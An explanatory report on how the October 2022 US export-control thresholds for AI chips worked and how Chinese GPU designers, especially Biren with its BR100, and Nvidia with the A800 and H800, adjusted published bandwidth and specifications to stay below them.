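# How US export-control performance thresholds shaped Chinese GPU designs

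## How a US rule reaches a chip designed in Shanghai and made in Taiwan

The United States requires a licence to export an artificial intelligence (AI) chip to China if the chip's performance reaches a numerical limit, called a threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, set the first thresholds in October 2022 (BIS, 2022) and rewrote them a year later. BIS justified the policy by citing the chips' value for weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

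The US limits apply to American sellers such as Nvidia, and also to Chinese companies that design their own chips but depend on a factory in Taiwan to make them. Some of these Chinese companies reportedly responded by lowering a chip's specifications until it fell just under the limits.

### What an AI chip consists of

A computer's central processing unit is good at branching decisions and coordinating tasks, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) applies the same mathematical operation to large amounts of data in parallel, as KrASIA's *Iluvatar CoreX becomes first Chinese GPGPU firm to gain HKEX listing approval* explains. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the hardware also suits neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, because they consist mostly of multiplications and additions on large grids of numbers. "AI accelerator" is the broader term for any chip meant for this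 arithmetic, whether or not it can also draw images.

A chip's compute units do its arithmetic. A typical unit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and a large chip has thousands of units working at once. Their combined speed is measured in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. Memory holds the numbers the units work on. In most data-centre accelerators this is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor in the same package. The processor is a die, a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and one package may contain several dies. The chip also has links to other chips, and the combined speed of these links is its interconnect bandwidth, measured in gigabytes per second (GB/s).

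The links between chips matter because nobody trains a large AI model on one chip. Training means running the model over an enormous body of data and adjusting its internal numbers after every batch. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, and one chip would take far too long anyway, so engineers divide the work among hundreds or thousands. They may give each chip its own share of the data, in which case the chips must combine their adjustments before the next step. Or they may give each chip a slice of the model, so that intermediate results have to pass from chip to chip. Either way, a chip with slow links spends part of its time waiting. Buyers are therefore paying for more than the raw speed of each chip, and many weaker chips can do some of the work of fewer strong ones. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that US officials had this substitution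 in mind when they revised the limits in 2023.

### Designers without factories

Most companies that design advanced chips do not manufacture them. Their engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to produce a file that describes the chip layer by layer. A foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs, makes the chip from that file.

Five Chinese designers matter most here. Biren, a Shanghai company founded in 2019, drew attention in 2022 with the BR100, a processor it claimed could match Nvidia's H100, according to The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO*. Moore Threads started in 2020. Caixin Global's *China's AI Chip Leaders Ride IPO Wave Amid Drive for Tech Self-Sufficiency* (2025) places it in Beijing, and China Daily (2026) describes its products as full-function GPUs. Veterans of the American chipmaker AMD founded MetaX. Iluvatar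 CoreX, another Shanghai company, makes general-purpose GPUs. The technology group Tencent backs Enflame (RSIS, 2026) and uses its processors (World Internet Conference, 2026).

These were small businesses. Bamboo Works puts 2024 revenue at 743 million yuan for MetaX, 438 million for Moore Threads and 337 million (under $50 million) for Biren. Iluvatar CoreX had delivered a total of 52,000 chips by the middle of 2025, while Nvidia shipped nearly two million in China in 2024 alone. The Chinese companies have grown quickly since then. Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Iluvatar CoreX each passed or approached 1 billion yuan in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Rising Revenues Mask Profit Hurdles for China's GPU Quartet* (2026).

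Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which dominates the world market for advanced chip manufacturing, was Biren's contract manufacturer. It halted all production for Biren after the October 2022 rule, according to the Wikipedia article *Biren Technology*. In the same rule, BIS also made it harder for a designer in Biren's position to switch to a Chinese foundry. It restricted the supply of American goods to any Chinese plant that made logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it.

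Chinese GPU designers can also depend on outside manufacturers for packaging, the stage that turns bare dies into usable chips. Caixin Global's *Chinese GPU Maker Iluvatar CoreX Seeks $475 Million in Hong Kong Listing* (2025) reports that Iluvatar CoreX's packaging was disrupted from November 2024 to February 2025, then resumed with another supplier.

### From an entry in a list to a refusal

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) contain the US export rules for commercial and dual-use goods. Sensitive products have entries in the Commerce Control List, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The October 2022 rule added ECCN 3A090 for advanced computing chips. The entry originally covered only chips that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more and had a processing score of 4800 or more. It applied to any chip that met both thresholds, whether the maker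 called it a GPU, a neural processor or a chip for a single application. A companion entry, ECCN 4A090, covered computers and circuit boards that contained such chips.

A chip that fell short of either threshold was usually covered by a much less restrictive entry, ECCN 3A991, which began at 8 TOPS or 150 GB/s. Exporters needed a licence to send these chips to countries such as Iran and North Korea, but usually not to China. One exception was a chip that the seller knew would go into a Chinese supercomputer. A difference of a few gigabytes per second could therefore determine whether a designer's chip needed a licence for sale to China.

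From 21 October 2022, anyone who exported a 3A090 chip to China, re-exported it there from a third country or transferred it within China needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The requirement also covered Hong Kong and, from January 2023, Macau, according to the BIS *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023).

BIS could grant licences, but it applied a presumption of denial, so officials would refuse an application unless the applicant gave them a reason to approve it. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, told industry that BIS would consider an item's non-commercial uses, the risk of diversion to the military, and whether foreign suppliers offered the same thing. Facilities of American and allied companies got a more open, case-by-case review, but this did not help Chinese chip designers. In practice, Biren or MetaX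 could either stay below the threshold or expect a refusal.

### The foreign direct product rule

None of this would touch a chip that left a factory in Taiwan for a customer in Shanghai if US law governed only goods that came from the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends it to some goods that never enter the country. The version that BIS wrote for advanced chips in 2022 applies when three conditions hold together:

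1. The item is the direct product of specified technology or software subject to US export law, or it comes from a plant that is itself, in whole or in some major component, the direct product of such American technology or software.
2. The item meets the performance limits of ECCN 3A090 or 4A090.
3. The seller knows that the item is bound for China, or for a component or computer that is bound for China.

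Advanced foundries have great difficulty avoiding the origin condition, because the whole industry uses American machines and software. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), any Chinese-designed 3A090 chip was likely designed with American software, made with equipment derived from American technology, or both, wherever the foundry is.

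The performance condition is part of the test for whether US law applies at all. Suppose TSMC makes two chips for the same Chinese customer on the same production line, one just above the limits and one just below. The stronger chip is subject to the EAR and needs a licence that BIS will probably refuse. The weaker chip falls outside this rule, even though it is made with American machines, and needs no licence unless some other control applies.

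### The design file as a controlled export

BIS also controls the design, before any chip exists. The October 2022 rule requires a licence to send certain production technology for a 3A090 chip from China to any destination if a company headquartered in China developed that technology with software subject to US export law. In practice this technology is the finished design file, so a Chinese company needs Washington's permission to send its own engineers' work to Taiwan. The control again relies on the foreign direct product rule, which applies because the designer used American EDA software. CSET points out that the control does not apply if the designer used no such software.

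This control covers a case that the control on finished chips would miss. A Chinese designer might ask TSMC to deliver its chips to Singapore, and the seller might not know that they would go on to China. The file still needs a licence, because the requirement depends on where the designer is headquartered, not where the chips end up. BIS defended this breadth by citing earlier Chinese-designed chips that had returned to China for military use. In October 2023 it extended the control to designers headquartered in any country under a US arms embargo.

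An ordinary order involves two licences, one for sending the design file to the foundry and one for shipping the chips back to the designer.

The file control has force because of General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to sell, buy, store, use, transport or otherwise deal with an item subject to the EAR knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. CSET gives the example of a Chinese company that designs a chip above the limits and sends the file to TSMC in Taiwan without a licence. At that point, only the Chinese company has broken US law. If TSMC then acts on the file knowing that the licence is missing, it commits its own violation, even though it has not shipped any chips to China.

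"Knowledge" here includes awareness that a violation is likely, and a firm is treated as knowing what any one of its employees knows. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore advised recipients outside China to consider confirming that a licence for the file existed. This is difficult for a foundry, which relies largely on what its customer says about how fast the chip will be.

The possible penalties include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. A foundry would presumably fear losing export privileges most, because that could cut its factories' supply of American equipment and software. The business of a company with Biren's revenue is worth very little compared with that risk. TSMC therefore had good reason to stop work on an order that might break the rules and wait, which gave Chinese designers good reason to bring their foundries chips that clearly complied.

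### Limits on the chip and limits on the buyer

The rules described so far depend on what a chip can do. BIS also restricts sales based on who is buying, through the Entity List, which names organisations that the US government considers a threat to its national security or foreign policy interests. The two kinds of restriction are easy to confuse because a company may be subject to both, and either may lead TSMC to stop deliveries.

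The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Additions* (2023) put Biren, Moore Threads and related companies, 13 entities in all, on the list from 17 October 2023. They now needed a licence for every item subject to the EAR, again under a presumption of denial. BIS also marked their entries with "footnote 4", which applies a separate foreign direct product rule to listed companies. This rule has conditions about the American technology used in production and the company's part in the transaction, but none about the chip's performance. Paul, Weiss' *Department of Commerce Tightens Restrictions on the Export of Advanced Computing Chips* quotes the bureau's summary that foundries need a licence to send chips to these companies or to anyone acting for them. Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Companies to Entity List* (2023) adds that these requirements come on top of any others in the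 regulations, so a listed company can't avoid them by keeping a chip below every performance threshold.

Thresholds and listings create different incentives. A threshold leaves the company free to trade but penalizes certain specifications, so engineers can change a chip's legal position by switching off some links or running the compute units more slowly. A listing applies to the company by name, whatever its chips' specifications, so it gives engineers no reason to aim just below a threshold, at 599 GB/s for example. A committee drawn from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. A listing may still change a company's chips indirectly, because a designer that loses access to TSMC has to rework its designs for another foundry's process.

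Some rules depend on both the buyer and the item. Since November 2023, a licence requirement has applied to companies headquartered in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country even when they operate elsewhere, and BIS confirmed in 2026 that it still applies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The requirement covers only advanced computing items, so it does not apply to chips below the thresholds.

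In the year between the October 2022 rule and its own addition to the US Entity List on 17 October 2023, Biren could hope to keep TSMC as its manufacturer by redesigning the BR100. After the listing it could not, whatever the chip's bandwidth. The same action did not list MetaX, Enflame or Iluvatar CoreX, so the performance thresholds still mattered for their chips.

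## The October 2022 test: processing performance and interconnect bandwidth

For a Chinese designer that was not on the Entity List, the need for a licence depended on how the Bureau of Industry and Security defined the two thresholds in ECCN 3A090, both of which a chip had to reach:

1. The 600 GB/s threshold applied to the chip's "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate". This rate counts traffic in both directions over all inputs and outputs, except those to volatile memory. A chip also qualified if someone could program it to reach the threshold.
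2. The 4800 threshold applied to the processing score, which is the chip's speed in TOPS multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

The 600 GB/s limit excluded traffic to and from volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off and includes HBM. Nvidia's A100, a widely used data-centre GPU, exchanges between 1,555 and 2,039 GB/s with its own memory, depending on the version, according to Nvidia's datasheet. If BIS had counted that traffic, almost any accelerator with HBM would have exceeded the limit, which would then have done little to distinguish one accelerator from another.

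### The processing score

Computers hold numbers as strings of bits, and longer strings give more precision. Neural networks can often manage with 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Halving the length lets the same silicon do about twice as many operations per second, so a limit on TOPS alone would have given one chip several different results. BIS got round this by multiplying speed by length. Its own examples are 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits and 300 teraflops at 16 bits, both of which come to 4800. (A teraflop is a trillion operations per second on floating-point numbers, the usual format for fractions.)

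The A100 follows this pattern exactly. Nvidia gives its peak speeds as 312 teraflops at 16 bits, 624 TOPS at 8 bits and 1,248 TOPS at 4 bits:

312 × 16 = 624 × 8 = 1,248 × 4 = 4,992

The chip was therefore 4% above the processing threshold. At 64 bits, its top speed is 19.5 teraflops and its score is only 1,248, but BIS specified in a technical note that the highest score across all bit lengths counted.

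Another note concerned sparse matrices, grids of numbers in which many entries are zero. Some chips can skip the zeros, and Nvidia advertises twice the speed for suitable matrices, which for the A100 means 624 teraflops at 16 bits. BIS counted only the speed for dense matrices, where the chip skips nothing. This helped mid-range chips. For example, a chip that managed 200 teraflops dense and 400 sparse at 16 bits scored 3,200 and stayed below the threshold, but its sparse speed would have put it above the threshold at 6,400. Anyone checking a chip therefore had to know whether a listed speed was dense or sparse. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, the A100's successor, lists sparse speeds, with a footnote explaining that the dense speeds are half as high.

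BIS also prevented designers from staying under the limit by dividing a chip's arithmetic among different kinds of circuit. The score combined the performance of the processors that execute instructions with that of what BIS called "primitive computational units", such as artificial neurons and multiply-accumulate circuits. Analog units counted at eight times their TOPS.

### Two limits joined by "and"

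The 2022 test did not cover chips with interconnect bandwidth below 600 GB/s, regardless of their processing speed. Nvidia, which had the most to lose in China, made two products that stayed below this limit.

Nvidia connects A100s directly to one another with its own link, NVLink. The datasheet lists 600 GB/s for NVLink and another 64 GB/s for PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between a computer's central processor and its add-in cards. NVLink alone put the A100 exactly at the bandwidth threshold.

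The A800 was an A100 with slower links. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists the data-centre version with the A100's speeds of 312 teraflops and 624 TOPS, but with NVLink at 400 GB/s. Nvidia gives the same NVLink speed for a workstation version, and a peak of 623.8 teraflops, which matches the A100's 16-bit figure with sparsity. The A800's processing performance score was still 4,992, but its total transfer rate was only 464 GB/s, including 64 GB/s over PCIe.

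Thubron's *China slows down its processors, Nvidia unveils less-powerful chip* reports that Nvidia told Reuters the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second claim mattered legally because BIS had included chips that could be programmed to reach 600 GB/s, so a limit that a customer could lift with new software would have left the chip controlled.

The H800 did the same for the H100. Lenovo Press lists its NVLink speed as 400 GB/s, compared with 600 GB/s for the H100 PCIe card and 900 GB/s for the H100 SXM module, which mounts directly on a server board. The scores below use dense 16-bit speeds.

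| Chip | Teraflops at 16 bits | Processing score | NVLink (GB/s) | Met the 2022 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 (SXM) | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes |
| H100 (PCIe) | 756.5 | 12,104 | 600 | Yes |
| H800 (PCIe) | 756.5 | 12,104 | 400 | No |

The H800 card had two and a half times the threshold score but needed no licence under 3A090 for sale to China. If it kept the H100's 128 GB/s PCIe connection, its total transfer rate was 528 GB/s. Lenovo Press lists the H800 at only 0.8 teraflops for 64-bit arithmetic, but this did not affect the test because only the highest score counted.

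Nvidia could in principle have brought the A100 under the processing limit of 4800 by permanently slowing its compute units by about 4%, without changing NVLink. The H100 would have had to give up 60 to 70% of its speed, depending on the version, to get under the same limit. Slowing its links instead would reduce performance much less, at least for customers whose work did not depend heavily on traffic between chips. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* describes the A800 and H800 as tailor-made workarounds.

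### Why bandwidth was in the test

The A100 sat just above one limit and exactly on the other, probably because officials set the limits with that chip in mind. On 26 August 2022, six weeks before BIS released the rule, the US government required Nvidia to obtain a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China and Russia. Nvidia disclosed this in a regulatory filing, which Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022) reproduces. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly equalled the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed. Officials had therefore chosen a two-part test based on the A100 before they published a general rule. This also gave Nvidia early notice of what a compliant chip would require, which may explain how it had the A800 in production by the third quarter.

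The choice of yardstick explains the numbers but not why BIS measured bandwidth, and the rule's background section gives no reason. Assistant Secretary Kendler came closest to giving one in her October 2022 briefing, when she described the controlled chips as very fast and able to send information to other chips very rapidly. She said that BIS had drafted the controls to reach only the most advanced chips and supercomputers then in existence, with as little effect on commerce as possible. Asked what definition of AI BIS had used, she replied that the controls were based on a chip's technical parameters, not on a definition of AI.

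BIS probably had two reasons for including a bandwidth limit. Fast links are a sign that a chip is suitable for large training runs and supercomputers. The limit also spares gaming graphics cards, which may do a great deal of arithmetic but seldom need fast connections to other GPUs. BIS's later conduct supports the second explanation, because when it dropped bandwidth from the definition in October 2023, it added an exemption for chips that scored below 4800 and were not designed or marketed for data centres.

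Bandwidth proved a less reliable sign of a chip's usefulness for training. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned of chips outside the 2022 test with "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

### The brochure rule

BIS told exporters to calculate TOPS at the theoretical maximum, with all processing elements running at once. It later added that exporters should use the highest value the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure for both TOPS and the transfer rate. Exporters therefore didn't have to test the chip in a laboratory, which takes time, requires a working sample, and may give results that depend on the software.

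Because the test relied on the manufacturer's published figures, an exporter could classify an A100 from its datasheet in a few minutes, and a manufacturer could not advertise 700 GB/s to customers while declaring 590 GB/s to officials. But those figures came from the company with the strongest reason to want a low number. They were also of limited help to a foundry, which might have to decide on an order before the designer had published any.

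Clock speed was a particular weakness of the test. A chip's circuits work in step with a clock, and its TOPS rise in proportion to the clock's frequency. Nvidia bases its peak figures for the A100 on the boost clock, a higher frequency that the chip uses when conditions allow. *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, pointed out that the speeds quoted for Biren's BR100 assumed a frequency of 1 gigahertz, which could easily change. If a company advertises a chip at 560 TOPS for 8-bit operations at 1 gigahertz, its score is 4,480. A customer who runs the same chip at 1.1 gigahertz gets 616 TOPS and a score of 4,928.

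A strict official might argue that the higher figure was always the theoretical maximum. The technical note did not specify which figure applied when a brochure understated what the hardware could do, or whether an old brochure still counted after the company had issued a new one with lower figures. These questions mattered to Biren, which lowered its published bandwidth after the rule appeared.

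### What the text left open

Bandwidth was harder to calculate than processing performance. Thubron reports that Chinese engineers told the Financial Times the method for calculating the transfer rate was unclear. One difficulty was deciding which ports to include. The phrase "all inputs and outputs" suggests that PCIe connections count along with the dedicated links between GPUs, although Kendler's phrase, "interconnect speed", could suggest a narrower measure. The A800 was under the limit either way. A chip with 560 GB/s of dedicated links and 64 GB/s of PCIe would be over the limit, at 624 GB/s, if both counted, but under it if only the dedicated links did.

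SemiAnalysis noted that BIS had not defined whether "integrated circuit" meant an individual die or the finished package. In a package with more than one die, the bandwidth between dies counted only if each die was a separate integrated circuit. The dies in the BR100 exchange data at 896 GB/s, so the definition could determine whether the rule covered that chip.

A designer might even have avoided the control whether the test applied to each die or to the whole package. For example, a package could contain two dies, each with a score of 3,000, joined at 900 GB/s and with 500 GB/s of links to the outside. Each die alone would exceed the bandwidth threshold but fall below the processing threshold. The package would score 6,000, but its external links would be too slow to meet the test. BIS later wrote that 3A090 applied to the performance of "a single chip", which does not settle whether a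 chip is one die or a whole package.

The rule partly addressed disabled links. BIS included chips that were "programmable to have" the controlled rate, which covered any link that a customer could switch back on through software. The rule did not mention circuits that the manufacturer had permanently disabled but left on the chip. SemiAnalysis objected that the US government could not check whether such circuits could be reactivated, and argued that it should not take the risk.

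The rule also covered wafers, the discs of silicon on which a foundry makes many dies at once. BIS had revised a general note so that exporters had to judge a wafer, finished or not, against the same parameters as a chip once the wafer's function was determined. SemiAnalysis overlooked this when it argued that TSMC could ship uncut wafers to China for a Chinese company to cut up and package. TSMC earns most of its revenue by sending wafers to other companies for this work. The note did not, however, explain how to apply a test of inputs and outputs to dies that nobody had yet connected to anything, or how to treat two dies that would later share a package.

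### What commenters asked, and what BIS answered

BIS put the rule into force immediately and invited comments afterwards. It answered the 43 relevant submissions in October 2023, in the same document that replaced the test. Several concerned the performance calculation in 3A090. One commenter objected that TOPS depended on the word "operations", which BIS had not defined and had no consistent meaning in the industry. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous.

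The technical notes show how much such a definition could change the operation count. For primitive computational units, BIS had set the count at 2*N* − 1 operations each time a unit updates an output from *N* inputs, with every adjustable weight counted as an input. A unit that combines four signals with four weights therefore performs 15 operations, whereas an ordinary count would give seven (four multiplications and three additions).

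Bit length had a similar problem. BIS defined it as the length of the longest input or output, but a circuit may multiply 16-bit numbers and add the results to a 32-bit running total. Under a literal reading of the definition, such a circuit had a bit length of 32, which doubled its score. A chip that performed 200 trillion of these operations per second could score 3,200 or 6,400 depending on the reading, and the two scores fell on opposite sides of the threshold.

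One commenter asked whether "bit-manipulation operations" might cover almost any data processing, including that done by a network router. BIS replied that it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment. Another commenter pointed out that a programmable logic chip cannot calculate or communicate until someone configures it, and asked for a practical manual. BIS considered writing a guide with its technical advisory committee but decided that simplifying the entry would work better.

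The request most relevant to Chinese redesigns was for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to define "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" and explain how to calculate it over all inputs and outputs. BIS replied that it was keeping the parameter and had rewritten the technical notes for clarity. However, the revised limits it described later in the same document used only total processing performance and performance density. BIS had dropped the bandwidth threshold without explaining which ports designers should have counted during the year it was in force.

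## Biren's BR100: from eight links to seven

Biren's BR100 had 512 GB/s of dedicated links to other GPUs and 128 GB/s of PCIe. The dedicated links alone were below the 600 GB/s limit, but adding PCIe brought the total to 640 GB/s, so whether PCIe counted could decide whether the chip needed a licence. Nvidia's A800 stayed below the limit either way. After the October 2022 rule, Biren removed one of the eight links from the published specification, which brought the total including PCIe below the limit.

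### The two products of August 2022

Biren launched the BR100 and a smaller chip, the BR104, on 9 August 2022. According to Huanqiu, the BR100 has two identical dies in one package and the BR104 has one, so most of the BR104's figures are half as high. Later that month, Biren's engineers described the design at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processors. *壁仞 BR100 GPGPU* (Hong and Xu, 2022) lists the BR100 as having 77 billion transistors on 1,074 square millimetres of silicon, made with a 7-nanometre process.

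Chipmaking machines can't print a single die as large as 1,074 square millimetres, so Biren split the chip in two. Smaller dies also waste less silicon when one has a defect, and Biren estimated that the split gave it 20% better yield and 30% more performance than a single large die. According to Chips and Cheese's *Hot Chips 34* (2022), TSMC mounts the two dies and four stacks of HBM on a shared base of silicon wiring. An 896 GB/s link between the dies lets software treat them as one GPU. Chips and Cheese puts each die at 537 square millimetres, although ServeTheHome's reporter, covering the talk live, thought they heard 477.

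The specifications below come from Wccftech's *Birentech Details China's Most Powerful GPU, The Biren BR100* (2022). BLink, Biren's counterpart to Nvidia's NVLink, connects its GPUs to each other.

| | BR100 | BR104 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies | 2 | 1 |
| Peak speed at 8 bits (TOPS) | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Peak speed at 16 bits (teraflops) | 1,024 | 512 |
| Memory | 64 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,640 | 819 |
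| BLink ports | 8 | 3 |
| BLink bandwidth (GB/s) | 512 | 192 |
| PCIe bandwidth (GB/s) | 128 | 128 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 550 | 300 |
| Sold as | Server module | PCIe card |

The BR104 card uses three of the four BLink ports on its die. Biren was therefore already planning to sell a product with an idle port two months before the US rule gave it a legal reason to do so.

In Biren's own tests of five AI workloads, the BR100 ran 2.4 to 2.8 times as fast as Nvidia's A100. Byrne and Demler calculated in *Biren GPGPU Aims for the Clouds* that it matched the throughput of the H100 SXM at 8 and 16 bits while using about 20% less power. But according to Chips and Cheese, its memory was about half as fast as the H100's, and it could not do 64-bit arithmetic, which rules out some scientific work.

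Accounts differ on how close the chips were to market. Biren's founder, Zhang Wen, called it a miracle that the company had gone from slides to mass production in three years. Byrne and Demler describe an earlier stage, in which Biren was sending BR104 samples to its first customers and expected volume production of the card in the fourth quarter of 2022. They report that Biren also planned to send out the first BR100 samples in that quarter; the rule came out in the quarter's first week.

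### The arithmetic

The BR100's processing score was far above the limit of 4800:

2,048 × 8 = 1,024 × 16 = 16,384

This is 3.4 times the threshold and slightly more than the H100 SXM's 15,832. Biren could not argue that the advertised speed depended on skipping zeros, because Byrne and Demler found that the chip gained no speed from sparse matrices. The tensor engines also handle 4-bit numbers. Hong and Xu listed no peak speed for these, but if it were twice the 8-bit speed, the score would be the same.

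To get below 4800, Biren would have had to slow the BR100 by 71%, from a clock of 1 gigahertz to about 290 megahertz. At that speed, the chip would have done fewer 8-bit operations per second than the A100. Biren would also have had to slow the BR104, which scored 8,192, by more than 40%. With cuts this large, neither product would have had much chance of success, so both depended on staying under the bandwidth threshold.

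Each BLink port carries 64 GB/s, counting both directions. With PCIe included, the totals are:

- BR100 with eight links: 8 × 64 + 128 = 640 GB/s
- BR100 with seven links: 7 × 64 + 128 = 576 GB/s
- BR104 die with all four links: 4 × 64 + 128 = 384 GB/s
- BR104 card with three links: 3 × 64 + 128 = 320 GB/s

The original BR100 exceeded the bandwidth limit by 40 GB/s. Removing one link cut its total bandwidth by 10%, leaving it 24 GB/s under the limit. The BR104 needed no change, even though it was well over the processing threshold.

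Biren's slides could also have misled a foundry or an official, because Hong and Xu listed 2.3 terabytes per second of "external I/O bandwidth" for the BR100, nearly four times the limit. The figure appears to include memory traffic, since 1,640 GB/s of memory bandwidth plus 640 GB/s for the links and PCIe comes to 2,280 GB/s. The US rule excluded volatile memory, so only the 640 GB/s counted.

Halving the PCIe connection would have saved the same 64 GB/s, but a BLink port was easier for Biren to give up. The PCIe connection links the chip to the server's central processor and, in the layout that Chips and Cheese describes, to the network as well. Biren's server connects each of eight GPUs directly to the other seven, which takes seven links per GPU. Before the rule came out, however, a Biren employee told SemiAnalysis that the company meant to use all eight links, for traffic between servers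 as well as within them.

### Two reports from Bloomberg

On 21 October 2022, two weeks after the rule, Bloomberg reported that Biren expected to keep using TSMC, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. One of them said TSMC and Biren had reviewed the designs together and concluded that the chip did not meet the criteria for restriction. Biren's view that it was complying with the law also came from an unnamed person. Both companies declined to comment, and the Commerce Department would not discuss individual companies.

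Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein, led by Mark Li, compared Chinese products with the new limits and wrote that Biren had a chip "fortunately just below the threshold". They were the only named people to give a view on the chip.

The Bernstein analysts' phrase "just below" best fits the BR100 at 576 GB/s, which is 4% below the limit. With eight links alone the chip was 15% below, and with eight links and PCIe it was above. Biren may therefore have lowered the published figure within two weeks of the rule, before Bernstein or TSMC checked it. However, Bloomberg did not mention a redesign, and the analysts may have counted the bandwidth some other way.

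A few days later, Bloomberg reported nearly the opposite. *TSMC Suspends Work for Chinese Chip Startup Amid US Curbs* (2022), which Data Center Knowledge carried on 25 October, reported that TSMC had suspended production of advanced chips for Biren to ensure it complied with US rules. The report relied on one unnamed person, who said that TSMC had not yet decided whether Biren's products met the threshold. When Bloomberg summarised its earlier story, it attributed the favourable conclusion to Biren and no longer mentioned TSMC.

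The two accounts conflict on what TSMC had concluded, and SemiAnalysis calls the first report false. They may conflict less than they seem to, because TSMC staff who worked with Biren could have accepted its arithmetic before more senior people or lawyers decided to wait. The suspension is better supported, because the Financial Times also reported it two weeks later.

The person who told Bloomberg about the suspension connected it with public information that Biren's products outperformed the A100. Speed alone did not subject a chip to export controls, but Biren had spent August advertising that it could beat a chip the US government had just restricted, and TSMC had to consider how that would look to an official. Slides showing eight BLink ports were also still circulating.

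TSMC also had little money at stake. Bernstein estimated that the new controls together would cost it 0.4% of its 2023 sales, and Biren accounted for only part of that.

Bloomberg did not say whether the halt covered the BR104, whose published bandwidth was well below the limit. TSMC could not easily have halted production for one product and not the other, because the BR104's die was also the main component of the BR100. Hong and Xu had presented the shared die as an advantage, under the heading "One Tapeout, Multiple Products" (a tapeout is the handover of a finished design to the foundry).

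Within about a week of the halt, Biren was reportedly planning to lay off a third of its staff. Tom's Hardware's *China's Largest GPU Developer Slashes Headcount Due to U.S. Sanctions* took this from a Taiwanese news site that cited unnamed sources. Later figures show a smaller decline. Zhang had spoken of a team of a thousand in August 2022. Biren Technology's *全球發售* (2025), the prospectus for its Hong Kong share sale, lists 657 research and development employees in June 2025, about 83% of the workforce, which implies a total of about 790. Research spending fell by 13% in 2023, from 1,018 million yuan to 886 million. These figures neither confirm nor disprove the report, because a deep cut followed by new hiring would also fit them.

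### The change to 576 GB/s

The Financial Times reported that Biren and the e-commerce group Alibaba were altering chips to stay within the US limits. Stratfor's *U.S., China* (2022) dates the report to 6 November. According to TechNode's summary, the report drew on six people and said Biren had changed the BR100's transfer rate from 640 to 576 GB/s, had begun redesigning chips, and hoped TSMC would make them. An unnamed senior engineer at Biren said there were "several ways" to calculate the rate.

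SemiAnalysis gives the same figure, explaining that Biren had cut the number of BLink ports on the BR100 from eight to seven and updated its website to match. This evidence is firmer than the evidence about TSMC's deliberations, because a company's website is public and two outlets reported the same number. But it concerns only a published specification and does not show that Biren had physically changed a chip.

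Biren's "redesign" seems much more likely to have disabled a port on the existing BR100 than to have been a new chip design. Biren could have switched the port off with software or disabled it permanently in the package, for example by leaving it unconnected. It might also have edited a web page and left the chip unchanged. Sending TSMC a new design without the port would have taken much longer and required new masks, the patterned plates that a foundry uses to print each layer. TechPowerUp notes that the chips in the report, including the BR100, had already gone into sample production, so Biren had working silicon. It had also already shown with the BR104 card that it could sell a die with one port idle. Neither company confirmed how the change was made.

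How the port was disabled mattered legally because a port that customers could switch back on with software would still count toward the threshold. Nvidia had given a public assurance on this point for the A800. The reports on Biren include no such assurance, only the company's general statement that it believed it was following the law.

### Was one link enough?

SemiAnalysis argued that the change was not enough. Its objections depend on how "integrated circuit" in the rule is interpreted and whether idle hardware counts. The table gives total bandwidth in GB/s under five readings of the rule. The last two count each die separately and include the link between dies.

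| Reading of the rule | BR100, eight links | BR100, seven links | BR104 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole package, BLink only | 512 | 448 | 192 |
| Whole package, BLink and PCIe | 640 | 576 | 320 |
| Whole package, with disabled BLink ports | 640 | 640 | 384 |
| Each die, active links | at least 1,152 | at least 1,088 | 320 |
| Each die, everything on the silicon | 1,280 | 1,280 | 1,280 |

Cutting the BR100 from eight links to seven brought it below the 600 GB/s limit only on the second reading. On the first, the chip was already below the limit with eight links, so the cut was unnecessary. On the other three, it was still above the limit with seven.

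Under the fourth reading, each die is a separate integrated circuit, and the 896 GB/s link between the dies exceeds the limit even without the BLink ports. Each die also has a processing score of 8,192, so it would be a controlled chip. Biren would therefore have needed a licence even if it had removed every external link.

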